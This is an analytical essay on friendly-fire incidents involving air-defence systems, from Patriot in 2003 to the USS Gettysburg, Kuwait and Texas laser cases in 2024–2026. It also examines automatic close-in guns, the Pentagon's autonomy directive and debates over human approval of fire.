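The Air Force made the quickest fix by barring Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This largely removed the risk to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, and it caused no deaths only because no further Iraqi missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to approve firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

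The Army's own changes took longer. It accepted that the software could be wrong, added checks before firing and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. Engineers upgraded the software and adjusted the controls. But Hawley found that courses were not much longer, that soldiers still left their posts before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. The screens kept their basic look even longer. Shortly before the Army set up its Futures Command in 2018, Defense News reported that Raytheon was planning the first new design in decades.

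Defenders of Patriot can point out that CSET credits the Army with decades of successful use and lists no friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot after 2003. There has been at least one allegation since, in 2024, when the Ukrainian member of parliament Mariana Bezuhla claimed that a Patriot had shot down one of Ukraine's own F-16s. She cited only her own information.

Even a record with no mistaken shootdowns would be hard to interpret. If none occurs in n comparable flights, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. The rate in 2003 was one in 20,500 flights, so showing an improvement would take about 61,500 flights without an error, all past batteries that were free to fire. Few batteries have operated that way, and if crews need the Air Force's permission to fire, a clean record is stronger evidence that the permission rule works than that the software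 does.

### From fast missiles to small, slow drones

A base also has about a minute to respond to a small drone (32 to 75 seconds in the earlier examples), so operators of counter-drone systems face the same temptation to accept the system's label instead of checking it.

Failure to answer an IFF signal is even weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the aircraft is a drone. Suppose hostile aircraft never reply and 99 per cent of friendly jets do. Silence then multiplies the odds that a jet is hostile by 100. If only 10 per cent of friendly drones carry a working transponder, silence multiplies the odds that a drone is hostile by just 1.1. Software that applied a rule written for jets would greatly overestimate the odds that a silent drone is hostile.

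Counter-drone units share another of Patriot's weak points, the self-defence exception. Even under "weapons hold", troops may fire to protect themselves. If software labels a friendly aircraft as an attacker heading for the unit, the exception applies and the order no longer protects the aircraft. A small counter-drone team may also have a poorer picture of the airspace than the isolated battery in Kuwait had.

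The consequences of a mistake differ more. If the target really is a quadcopter, the worst outcome is usually the loss of a friendly drone and some falling debris. But in Patriot's fatal errors, the software misclassified crewed aircraft as missiles. A counter-drone system could similarly misclassify a helicopter or light aeroplane as an attack drone, since both can fly low and slowly. The risk depends on what the effector can reach. A short-range gun could not have hit a Tornado at 17,938 feet, even if its software had misclassified the aircraft, but it could hit a helicopter on approach to the base.

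That suggests a stricter condition for automatic fire than a person's approval. The defenders need to keep crewed aircraft out of the weapon's range or be able to recognise them without relying on a working transponder. If they can do neither, an operator who has a minute to judge a symbol on a screen, and has been told to trust the system, adds little protection.

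## USS Gettysburg, Kuwait and Texas: friendly aircraft shot down on human decisions

In the Patriot shootdowns, crews accepted a label that software had produced. In December 2024, sailors on the American cruiser USS Gettysburg themselves mislabelled two friendly jets, although an automatic check should have stopped the ship from firing at them. In 2026 the US military shot down a drone that reportedly belonged to another federal agency, and Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters.

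An obvious remedy is to compare every target with known friendly flights and lock the trigger if there is a match. This might have prevented these shots, depending on which part of the decision went wrong.

### What a decision to fire requires

Before firing, defenders must identify the target to the standard set by the current weapons control status, such as "weapons tight" or "weapons free". That standard is part of the rules of engagement, the orders governing when, at what and with how much force troops may fire. The rules might allow troops to shoot at a drone diving on a barracks but not at one only filming it.

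A sergeant who is sure that a drone is hostile and that the rules allow a shot may still need a captain's permission to fire. At home in peacetime, the authority to fire also depends on statute. US law lets the Defense Department disable drones that threaten certain military sites, but the department must coordinate with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if this could affect aviation safety.

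The airspace must also be clear. No other aircraft should be in the path of the missile, shell or beam, or so close to the target that a missile's seeker might pick it instead. Finally, somebody has to judge the harm on the ground. If air resistance is ignored, a drone hit in level flight at height h and speed v lands a distance

x = v × √(2h / g)

further on, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A drone hit at 500 metres while flying at 50 metres per second comes down about 500 metres beyond the point of impact. Air resistance shortens that distance, and an intact wing can lengthen it.

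| Requirement | What software can check well | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Whether a valid friendly reply or position report has arrived | Whether silence means an enemy |
| Rules of engagement | Fixed limits on area, height, speed and hours | Whether the drone's behaviour amounts to an attack |
| Authority | Whether a named person has approved and the permission is still valid | Whether that person understood the situation |
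| Clear airspace | Whether any aircraft on the display is near the line of fire | Whether there are aircraft that nobody has detected |
| Harm below | Roughly where the wreck will fall | Who is standing there, unless a sensor is watching |

### The night in the Red Sea

Gettysburg directed air defence for the ships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days earlier, according to The War Zone. It took no part in planning the strikes that Truman's jets flew against Yemen on 21 December.

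Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a timeline based on the Navy's 152-page investigation. The jets took off at about 5 pm. From about 6 pm until just after 9 pm, the group lost Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft exchange positions and identities. The Houthis struck back sooner than expected, and commanders switched more of the strike jets to hunting drones and missiles. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded Gettysburg, told investigators that this had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns.

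The group had come under real attack, and a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said that it had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two one-way attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. A Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online described some confusion afterwards about whether the attack had ended.

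Gettysburg's crew believed all the friendly jets had landed, but a Super Hornet tanker was still approaching the carrier, followed by another Super Hornet it had recently refuelled. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having equipment trouble. A new shift had also taken over in the ship's combat information centre, where the crew track and engage targets. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know the IFF system was malfunctioning. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

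The cruiser fired at the tanker at 11.25 pm Greenwich time, or 2.25 am in Yemen. The two airmen saw the missile climb and assumed it was chasing a drone they had been looking for. Then it turned towards them, and they ejected about three seconds before impact, according to an unnamed source in The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet*. About a minute after the first launch, Gettysburg fired at a second jet. Its pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

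### Who knew that the jet was friendly

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of Gettysburg's type, published an account of the shootdown in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* months before the Navy released its findings. He relied on unnamed sources, so his details are less certain than the official ones. He writes that at least two operators aboard Gettysburg correctly identified the aircraft as friendly.

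One operator had received a valid reply from the tanker jet to the encrypted IFF signal. The ship then reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when the radar picked the jet up again, somebody labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system. At least one person on the carrier announced on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but according to Eyer, she was not forceful enough to be heard over the noise.

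The official findings are consistent with this account but don't confirm all of it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague, especially a senior one, is about to make a mistake. No public account describes anyone aboard objecting aloud before the first launch. The War Zone reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

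A lawyer was the first person on the admiral's staff to notice the mistake, after seeing friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile at 11.25. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the admiral, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

Strike groups use what the Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate commander acts unless a superior objects. This resembles having a human on the loop, except that the supervisor is watching another officer instead of a machine. In both cases, the supervisor may react too late. The shots came about a minute apart, so a supervisor who needed five minutes to react could not have prevented the second. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators thought the admiral should have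 prevented it.

Investigators called Hodges' decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", but accepted that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had constrained him. They also thought that physiological and psychological factors, possibly including fatigue, might have reduced the watch team's grasp of events. The evidence for fatigue is much weaker than the evidence for poor teamwork and equipment. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk.

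### How long the crew had

A sea-skimming cruise missile leaves a ship little time to respond. With a radar antenna 16 metres up and a missile at 4 metres, the horizon formula gives a detection range of about 25 km. At 280 metres per second, a plausible speed for such a missile, it would arrive in 88 seconds. The ship's own missile needs part of that time to reach it, so a crew that believed the label had good reason to hurry.

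The crew had much more time to identify a friendly jet. These aircraft had taken off hours earlier from a carrier in the same group, and the crew could have prepared for their return at any point. The outgoing shift could have mentioned the IFF fault in one sentence. Task & Purpose quotes the finding that sailors across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

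The threshold formula worked out for Tower 22 helps explain why a ship's crew might fire on doubtful evidence. If a missile left alone would kill 20 sailors on average and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen, the crew should fire at anything with more than a 9 per cent chance of being a missile.

But a cruiser also has guns and decoys, and other ships can help. If those would stop nine missiles in ten, holding fire on a missile would result in two deaths on average, and the threshold for firing rises to 50 per cent. A crew that trusts these defences therefore has a reason to check again before firing.

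On these figures, the stuck report about the jet's radar could have mattered a great deal. If the crew were 90 per cent sure that the track was a missile, and an operator was 50 times as likely to report those emissions from a Super Hornet as from a missile, the report would have lowered the probability of a missile to about 15 per cent (odds of 9 to 50). A crew that trusted its inner defences should then have held fire, but one that expected to lose 20 sailors should still have fired.

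### The automatic check on Gettysburg

According to Eyer, Gettysburg automatically sends an encrypted IFF signal before any missile launch, and its missile system will not fire if it receives a valid reply. The cruiser therefore already had a form of the proposed trigger lock when it fired at both jets.

The lock works only if it receives the IFF reply. Eyer writes that the Aegis software handling IFF had three faults that nobody had disclosed to the ship. IFF replies, electronic-warfare reports and the Link 16 messages in which aircraft give their identity and position sometimes got stuck in the software. Another system, which shares tracking data between ships and should have identified the jet independently, was down, and the ship had not reported this.

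The investigation broadly supports this account. Sailors described old IFF data that stayed on the screen and replies that the system failed to match with its shared tracks. A senior officer told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million to correct Aegis deficiencies.

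Eyer also passes on a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all. To the cruiser's crew, that would look the same as a message stuck in the computer.

Adding more checks of the same kind would help less than it seems, because they can all fail together. Suppose IFF, Link 16 and the electronic-warfare system each recognise a friendly jet 95 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it once in 8,000 times (0.05³ = 0.000125). If all three depend on one program that fails 2 per cent of the time, they all miss it about once in 50 times, which is about 160 times as often.

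The design also allowed the crew to fire on an aircraft that had not replied. A safer version would test whether replies can get through. It could regularly query an aircraft that the crew know to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter, and warn them if its reply did not appear on the display. The new shift would then have learned that a missing reply was very weak evidence that night that a jet was hostile.

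A simpler check, which does not depend on signals from the jet, is for the carrier to count how many aircraft have taken off and how many have landed. If Gettysburg's display had shown that two or three jets were still out, the crew would have known that they were wrong about the landings. The carrier would need to send the count to the cruiser by voice if Link 16 was down. The count could not show which track was a jet, but it would have given Hodges a strong reason to ask.

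Height might have helped too. Anti-ship cruise missiles usually fly close to the water, at least near the end. The missile fired at the second Super Hornet was still climbing as it passed, which suggests that the jet was well above the sea. A rule requiring a second look at every high "cruise missile" might have saved both aircraft, though it would also give an enemy missile that flew high a few more seconds, and at 280 metres per second a missile covers 2.8 km in ten seconds.

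A working check against known friendly flights would probably have stopped both shots. The Navy had installed such a check but had not made sure that the crew would notice when it failed.

### Three jets over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the day after the drone strike on Port Shuaiba, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters by mistake. US Central Command confirmed the losses and said Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones had been attacking at the time. All six crew members ejected and survived.

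Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a more specific account from the Wall Street Journal. According to that account, a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the F-15s after they appeared on local radar, and all three hit. Iranian drones were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace when the pilot fired. This doesn't contradict Central Command, since air defences include fighters as well as ground batteries. But the claim that one pilot fired all three missiles comes from the press, not from either government.

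Neither government appears to have published an investigation, so it is unclear whether the pilot saw the jets or relied on a controller's description, who gave permission to fire, whether anybody tried IFF, and how much time passed between the three missiles. If the pilot fired them all within a few seconds, one wrong decision destroyed three aircraft before anyone could see its result. If the gaps were longer, someone might have been able to stop the later shots, as the admiral's staff could have done in the Red Sea.

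A check to stop the Kuwaiti pilot from firing would have to run in the jet or at the control centre that directed it, because a lock on a ground battery's missiles would have had no effect on a fighter. Allies also need compatible IFF equipment and the right codes, as the 2003 loss of the British Tornado over Kuwait showed. An automatic comparison could have warned Kuwaiti controllers if they had received the F-15s' routes in time and had the means to match them with radar tracks. No public information shows whether they had the routes or the means.

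An F-15E flies much faster than a propeller-driven Shahed, which travels at 50 metres per second, so a simple speed check could have classified them correctly, but it could not have distinguished an American fighter from an Iranian one. The claim that automatic checks would have prevented these losses is plausible but untested.

Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire brought down an American F-16 that crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). Until Central Command reports its findings, the crash is not evidence for or against any kind of check.

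### Two lasers in Texas

On 11 February 2026 the FAA suddenly closed the airspace over El Paso, a Texas city on the Mexican border. It announced a ten-day closure but lifted it within hours. Officials first attributed the closure to drones flown by Mexican drug cartels. According to press reports citing unnamed sources, the FAA acted because Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the federal border agency, had used a counter-drone laser on loan from the Pentagon before the FAA had agreed on how to keep aircraft safe. At least one target reportedly turned out to be a party balloon.

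The second incident is better established. On 26 February the military fired a laser at a drone near Fort Hancock, about 80 km south-east of El Paso. The Pentagon, the FAA and CBP acknowledged the engagement in a joint statement and said the drone had seemed threatening and had been flying in military airspace. Members of Congress said it belonged to CBP.

No public account suggests that either incident happened because people had only seconds to decide. Agreeing on safeguards for a laser takes days or weeks, and the agencies could have done it before anyone switched the weapon on. Near Fort Hancock, one part of the government would have known whose drone it was while another was deciding whether to destroy it. Faster identification software would have helped only if it had access to data on CBP's flights.

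Lasers need unusually strict control of the airspace because a beam that misses its target keeps going. A beam aimed five degrees above the horizon at a drone 2 km away is about 1,700 metres up after 20 km, where an airliner could be descending towards a runway. Whether the beam could still hurt a pilot's eyes at that distance depends on its power, its spread and the weather.

Software is well suited to this check. It can use the positions that aircraft broadcast to calculate the angle between the beam and each aircraft, and stop the laser from firing if an angle is too small. It can repeat this many times a second as the beam follows a drone, which no operator could do by hand. Some gliders, balloons and light aircraft broadcast nothing, so a radar or camera would have to detect them.

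A lock based on a list of friendly flights could have protected the CBP drone if the agency had entered its flight and the laser crew's system had received it. It would not have protected the party balloon at El Paso, which had no flight plan to enter. A lock that prevented firing until the FAA entered its approval would have stopped that shot, along with every other use of the laser.

### What a lock should do when data are missing

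Gettysburg's lock allowed fire unless a friendly reply arrived. A stricter lock would block fire until it had current data on friendly flights, a clear line of fire and valid permission. Defenders can use the same threshold formula to decide which lock suits a site. If hitting an airliner would be 10,000 times as bad as letting a drone film a border post, they need to be more than 99.99 per cent certain of their target. No classifier described so far comes close to that, so the lock there should block fire when data are missing.

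For a ship under missile attack, the same rule could be fatal. An enemy might jam the link that carries the friendly positions, which would keep the ship's weapons locked. The crew therefore needs a way to override the lock, preferably one that requires two people and lasts for only one engagement. But if the lock routinely blocks correct shots, the crew will learn to override it without checking, and it will give friendly aircraft little or no protection.

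Friendly drones are harder to protect than friendly jets because they often lack IFF equipment, and a unit may launch a small one without telling anybody. Large drones are also at risk. Ubirata Online reports that in February 2024 a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Red Sea, and that the drone survived only because the ship's radar malfunctioned and the missiles never reached it.

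A commander who wants a lock to cover friendly drones therefore has to get every unit, ally and civilian agency to report its flights before take-off. Each entry should expire, because an old one could protect an enemy drone that happened to follow the same route. The system should also show the crew when the list was last updated, because an empty list might mean either that no friendly drones are flying or that no one has updated it since the last shift.

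## Automatic close-in guns and the rules that allow them

Since 1980, US Navy ships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find a missile, classify it as a threat and shoot it down without anyone approving the shot. The gun doesn't try to identify whose aircraft it is firing at. A lock that blocked fire whenever data on friendly aircraft were missing would be unworkable on a ship's last line of defence, because the missile may be five seconds away. Navies tolerate the lack of identification because of where, when and at what the gun fires, and those conditions don't all hold for drones.

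### From search to reassessment

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with a search radar and a tracking radar on the same mount. In automatic mode, the search radar sweeps the area around the ship, and a computer tests each track's speed and course to judge whether it is a threat. The computer discards anything moving away, then checks whether each remaining object's speed is between a lower and an upper limit and whether the object is heading for the ship or could still turn towards it. The test does not use IFF.

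The course check rests on simple geometry. If an object at distance R flies θ degrees off a straight line to the ship and does not turn, it will pass at a distance of

d = R × sin θ

At 4 km, an object heading 5 degrees off a direct course to the gun will pass within 350 metres of it, while one 30 degrees off will pass 2 km away. The real test has to allow wider angles than this geometry suggests because missiles can turn, but a wider test also includes more friendly aircraft.

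When a track passes the test, the tracking radar takes over and the mount turns towards the target. The computer must aim well ahead of the target, because a round takes about two seconds to travel 1.5 km, roughly the limit of the gun's useful range, and a missile flying at 280 metres per second covers 560 metres in that time. Once the gun fires, the radar tracks the rounds as well as the missile. The computer measures how far the stream of rounds is from the target and corrects the aim as the gun fires. When the radar shows that the target has broken up or no longer threatens the ship, the gun stops and the search begins again.

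Newer versions fire 4,500 rounds a minute from a 1,550-round magazine, which is enough for about 21 seconds of fire, or seven three-second bursts. A large enough attack would empty the magazine no matter how quickly the computer made firing decisions.

In the mid-2000s the US Army put the gun on a trailer to protect bases in Iraq, as part of a system called C-RAM (counter rocket, artillery and mortar). Separate radars detect an incoming rocket or mortar shell, and software calculates where it will land, warns the people there and points the gun. The ship's gun fires solid metal rounds, but the land version fires explosive ones that blow up in the air if they miss, because they might otherwise land on the base or its neighbours. In January 2022 a C-RAM gun shot down two winged attack drones near Baghdad airport.

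### What the crew decides

The crew's main decision is when to switch the gun to automatic. In manual mode, the gun does everything except fire, and an operator presses the button. In automatic mode, it fires by itself, but the crew can stop it with a hold-fire control. They can also change the speed limits and restrict the sector in which the gun may fire. Built-in stops keep it from shooting into the ship's masts and decks.

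A captain who switches the gun to automatic is identifying targets in advance, because anything fast, close and heading for the ship then counts as hostile until somebody switches the gun back.

After that, a human on the loop can do little with the hold-fire control in the time available. A missile travelling at 280 metres per second crosses the last 1.5 km in 5.4 seconds. If an operator needs two seconds to notice that the gun is firing at the wrong target and press the control, the gun will already have fired 150 rounds. The control works best for dangers that the crew can foresee, such as their own helicopter coming in to land.

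### The gun's accidents

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a practice target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators found that the ship's gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

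Nobody was attacking, so the officer had time to wait. The gun's software could not tell a towing aircraft from a towed target if both met its test. An IFF check would probably have prevented the accident, and it would have added no risk in an exercise, since a practice target does no harm if it gets through.

Other accidents involved different steps. In 1989 the USS El Paso's gun destroyed a practice drone off the American east coast, then fired again at the falling wreck because its software had reassessed the target and classified it as a threat. Rounds hit the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. In the 1991 Gulf War the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar. The frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx in automatic mode, and according to the official account the gun fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri,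 two to three miles away. Rounds that miss keep going for several kilometres, so a "short range" gun can endanger ships beyond the distance at which it can hit a missile.

Crews have also suffered from leaving the gun inactive. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. In 2006 a Hezbollah missile killed four sailors on the Israeli corvette Hanit, also equipped with Phalanx. Its crew had reportedly not activated the automatic defences, partly because Israeli aircraft were flying nearby. That was a reasonable precaution against friendly fire, but it left the ship undefended at close range.

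On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its close-in gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. Officials told CNN that the missile had come within about a mile, whereas American ships had destroyed earlier ones at eight miles or more. A missile flying at 280 metres per second covers a mile in less than six seconds, so if anyone had to approve the shot, they had to do so almost immediately. Reports did not say which mode the gun was in, or why the ship's longer-range missiles had not stopped the attack sooner. Gravely's success is good evidence that a ship needs such a gun, but one engagement cannot show how often the gun would choose a wrong target.

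### From a ship at sea to a town

Automatic fire is tolerable on a ship because the gun's range is short, few friendly aircraft are nearby, the targets are fast and distinctive, and the crew switches the gun on only briefly. All four conditions hold less well when a gun defends a town against slow drones.

| | Missile attack on a ship at sea | Slow drone over a town |
|---|---|---|
| Beneath the line of fire | Mostly open water | Streets and homes |
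| Friendly aircraft nearby | Few, many of them from the same naval group | Helicopters, light aircraft, friendly drones |
| Typical target speed | 280 m/s | 50 m/s |
| Time switched on | Minutes, if there is a warning | Hours, possibly every night |
| Time to cross the last 1.5 km | 5.4 s | 30 s |

The change in speed weakens the threat test the most. If the crew sets the lower limit at 150 metres per second, the gun ignores every helicopter and light propeller aeroplane. To catch a propeller-driven Shahed, they would have to lower it to perhaps 30 metres per second, and both kinds of aircraft would then meet the speed test too. A medical helicopter flying towards a hospital next to the gun would meet both the speed test and the course test. The software would need better evidence, such as a camera image or flight plans, and could then make the kind of classification errors that occurred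 in Israel.

The longer a gun stays in automatic mode, the more friendly aircraft have a chance to meet the test. If two friendly aircraft a day come within the gun's reach and one in 1,000 of them meets the test, a gun left in automatic mode all year would fire at a friendly aircraft about 0.7 times a year. A gun switched on for only 20 minutes during each of 50 attacks a year would do so about once in 700 years. The second figure is too optimistic because fighters and helicopters often take off in response to an attack. It also assumes that the crew gets a warning. Nobody at Port Shuaiba got one, so a gun switched on only after a warning would have stayed off.

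Self-destructing rounds reduce the danger on the ground but don't remove it. A three-second burst contains 225 rounds. If 1 per cent of them fail to explode in the air, about two live rounds fall on the town after each burst, or 90 in a night of 40 bursts.

The slow drone also gives the operator more time. Thirty seconds is enough to look at a camera image and approve one shot, so the main argument for the Phalanx's automatic mode does not apply to a single Shahed. It does apply when ten arrive together, because the operator then has only three seconds for each.

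### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets American policy on such weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Phalanx in automatic mode fits that definition, although it is decades older than current artificial intelligence.

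The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before development and again before fielding.

Weapons like the Phalanx are exempt from that senior review. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the exemption covers supervised systems that intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" against installations and their personnel, or that defend crewed platforms such as ships. It also covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and robotic vehicles, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some jamming, against equipment. Exempt weapons that use lethal force may select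 only "materiel" targets, meaning objects rather than people. They must still pass testing and a legal review.

The 2023 wording is wider than the earlier one in some places. The earlier text from the U.S. Department of Defense covered "local defense" of "manned installations" and "onboard defense" of crewed platforms. The 2023 text added the protection of uncrewed vehicles and networked defence of crewed platforms, in which one ship's sensors can direct another ship's weapon. It also removed the word "human" before "operator" in the main definition, but this changed little because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes, the text defines an operator as a person. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judges that the update clarified the policy without changing it substantially. That is fair for weapons in general, but the additions matter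 for air defence, where a gun may now fire on tracks from a sensor its own crew does not control.

The exemption fits the Phalanx at sea very well, but it fits a gun at an air base beside a town equally well, because it depends on what the weapon defends and how urgently, not on who lives under the line of fire. It also doesn't specify how many seconds make an attack time-critical. A weapon that selects only objects can still kill people if its software mistakes a crewed aeroplane for a drone. The directive's list of possible causes of failure, quoted by Human Rights Watch, includes decoys, spoofing and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The Missouri's chaff belongs on that list, even though a friendly ship launched it.

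There is little evidence of how the senior review works in practice. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that, ten years after the first directive, the responsible official confirmed that no part of the department had ever triggered the full process. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not disclose whether any weapon had been through it since. The exemption has therefore affected the weapons crews use more than the review has.

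Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 version, points out that the original directive did not require this and that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon supports CSIS's account. The official's claim is true only if switching a gun to automatic counts as being in the loop for every shot it then fires, a reading so broad that it excludes almost nothing.

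### The revision ordered in 2026

The Pentagon did not replace the directive in 2025, and in June 2026 the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) still described the 2023 version as current. That month President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which requires a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The deadline passed in September, but no revised text appeared to be public by late November, so the 2023 exemption is still the best guide to what the rules allow.

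Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the haste in a letter to Defence Secretary Hegseth, first reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by software that recommends targets. He warned that an enemy could deliberately trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident, and that host countries might then restrict American bases or overflights. His scenario is speculative, but an enemy who knew the threat test's speed and course limits might be able to design a false target that meets them.

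*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June, a step that does not make it law. The bill would make human judgement and ultimate human responsibility part of the legal framework, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

Hegseth's 28 September order to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment could reach crews sooner. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete a weapon's review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo does not change the rules on operational use. Its effect on automatic guns will depend on what counts as the same use. A gun that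 is safe at a desert outpost should need a new review before a crew sets it up beside a suburb.

### The case for approving fire in advance

Officers and officials who favour automatic defence mainly cite speed. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine. The doctrine predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones in which AI starts them and people monitor it. It says future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

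Military opinion is more divided than the doctrine suggests. According to the Associated Press, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. But he said people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that in a saturation drone attack, requiring a person to approve every interception can lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised machine fire under rules set beforehand. It gives the example of a Ukrainian interceptor drone that doesn't need approval for each target. The authors want people to approve slow, high-stakes decisions individually and machines to handle numerous, urgent defensive ones. They also want commanders to state, for each type of mission, where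 in the process people are involved and what that arrangement sacrifices.

The argument holds only while the attack lasts, because the same setting becomes dangerous once real targets are rare, as with Patriot in 2003.

### When approval is only nominal

The Cipher Brief's more serious criticism is of human control as armies practise it now. A person may still have to press a button, but if targets arrive faster than anyone can examine them, the person can only agree. The number of targets that reviewers can properly check is

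n = k × t / s

where k is the number of reviewers, t the time available and s the time that each check takes. At the imaginary air base, the slower drones left 80 seconds for identifying and deciding. If a check takes 20 seconds, one officer can examine four drones. If 12 arrive together, the officer has under seven seconds for each. Against the jet-powered type, with 20 seconds left, one officer can check one.

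The article's main evidence comes from offensive targeting. Ukraine's Avengers software finds up to 12,000 enemy targets a week, and people validate them. That is one every 50 seconds around the clock, too many for one analyst, but ten analysts on duty at all times would each have more than eight minutes per target. The weekly total alone therefore does not show that approval is a formality. The article gives no figures for how many recommendations reviewers reject, or how often those rejections are correct. Its reasoning is more convincing for air defence, where defenders cannot leave targets waiting for review.

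A commander could test whether human approval prevents mistaken engagements by adding friendly tracks mislabelled as hostile to an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they approve nearly all of them, the approval step gives little protection, while it delays each engagement by seconds and leaves a person to blame for mistakes. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in much the same position, though each had only one target to review.

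An alternative to removing the button is to let the software fire by itself only at tracks that pass a strict test, such as those of small, low aircraft on a course and in an area closed to friendly flights, and send the rest to a person. If ten of the 12 drones passed, the officer would have 40 seconds for each of the other two. The danger would then be that the test passes a track it should not, because nobody checks the tracks that pass.

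### What the Red Cross would allow

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC repeated these demands in November 2026. Since 2021 it has proposed that the permitted weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, and be used only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It has also proposed limits on how long they operate, the area they cover and how many targets they attack, and a requirement that people be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off.

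The Red Cross is concerned about these weapons because the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) uses this to distinguish them from remotely piloted drones. A Phalanx crew also does not know which missile the gun will fire at, but they know the area to within a few kilometres and the time to within the minutes the gun is on.

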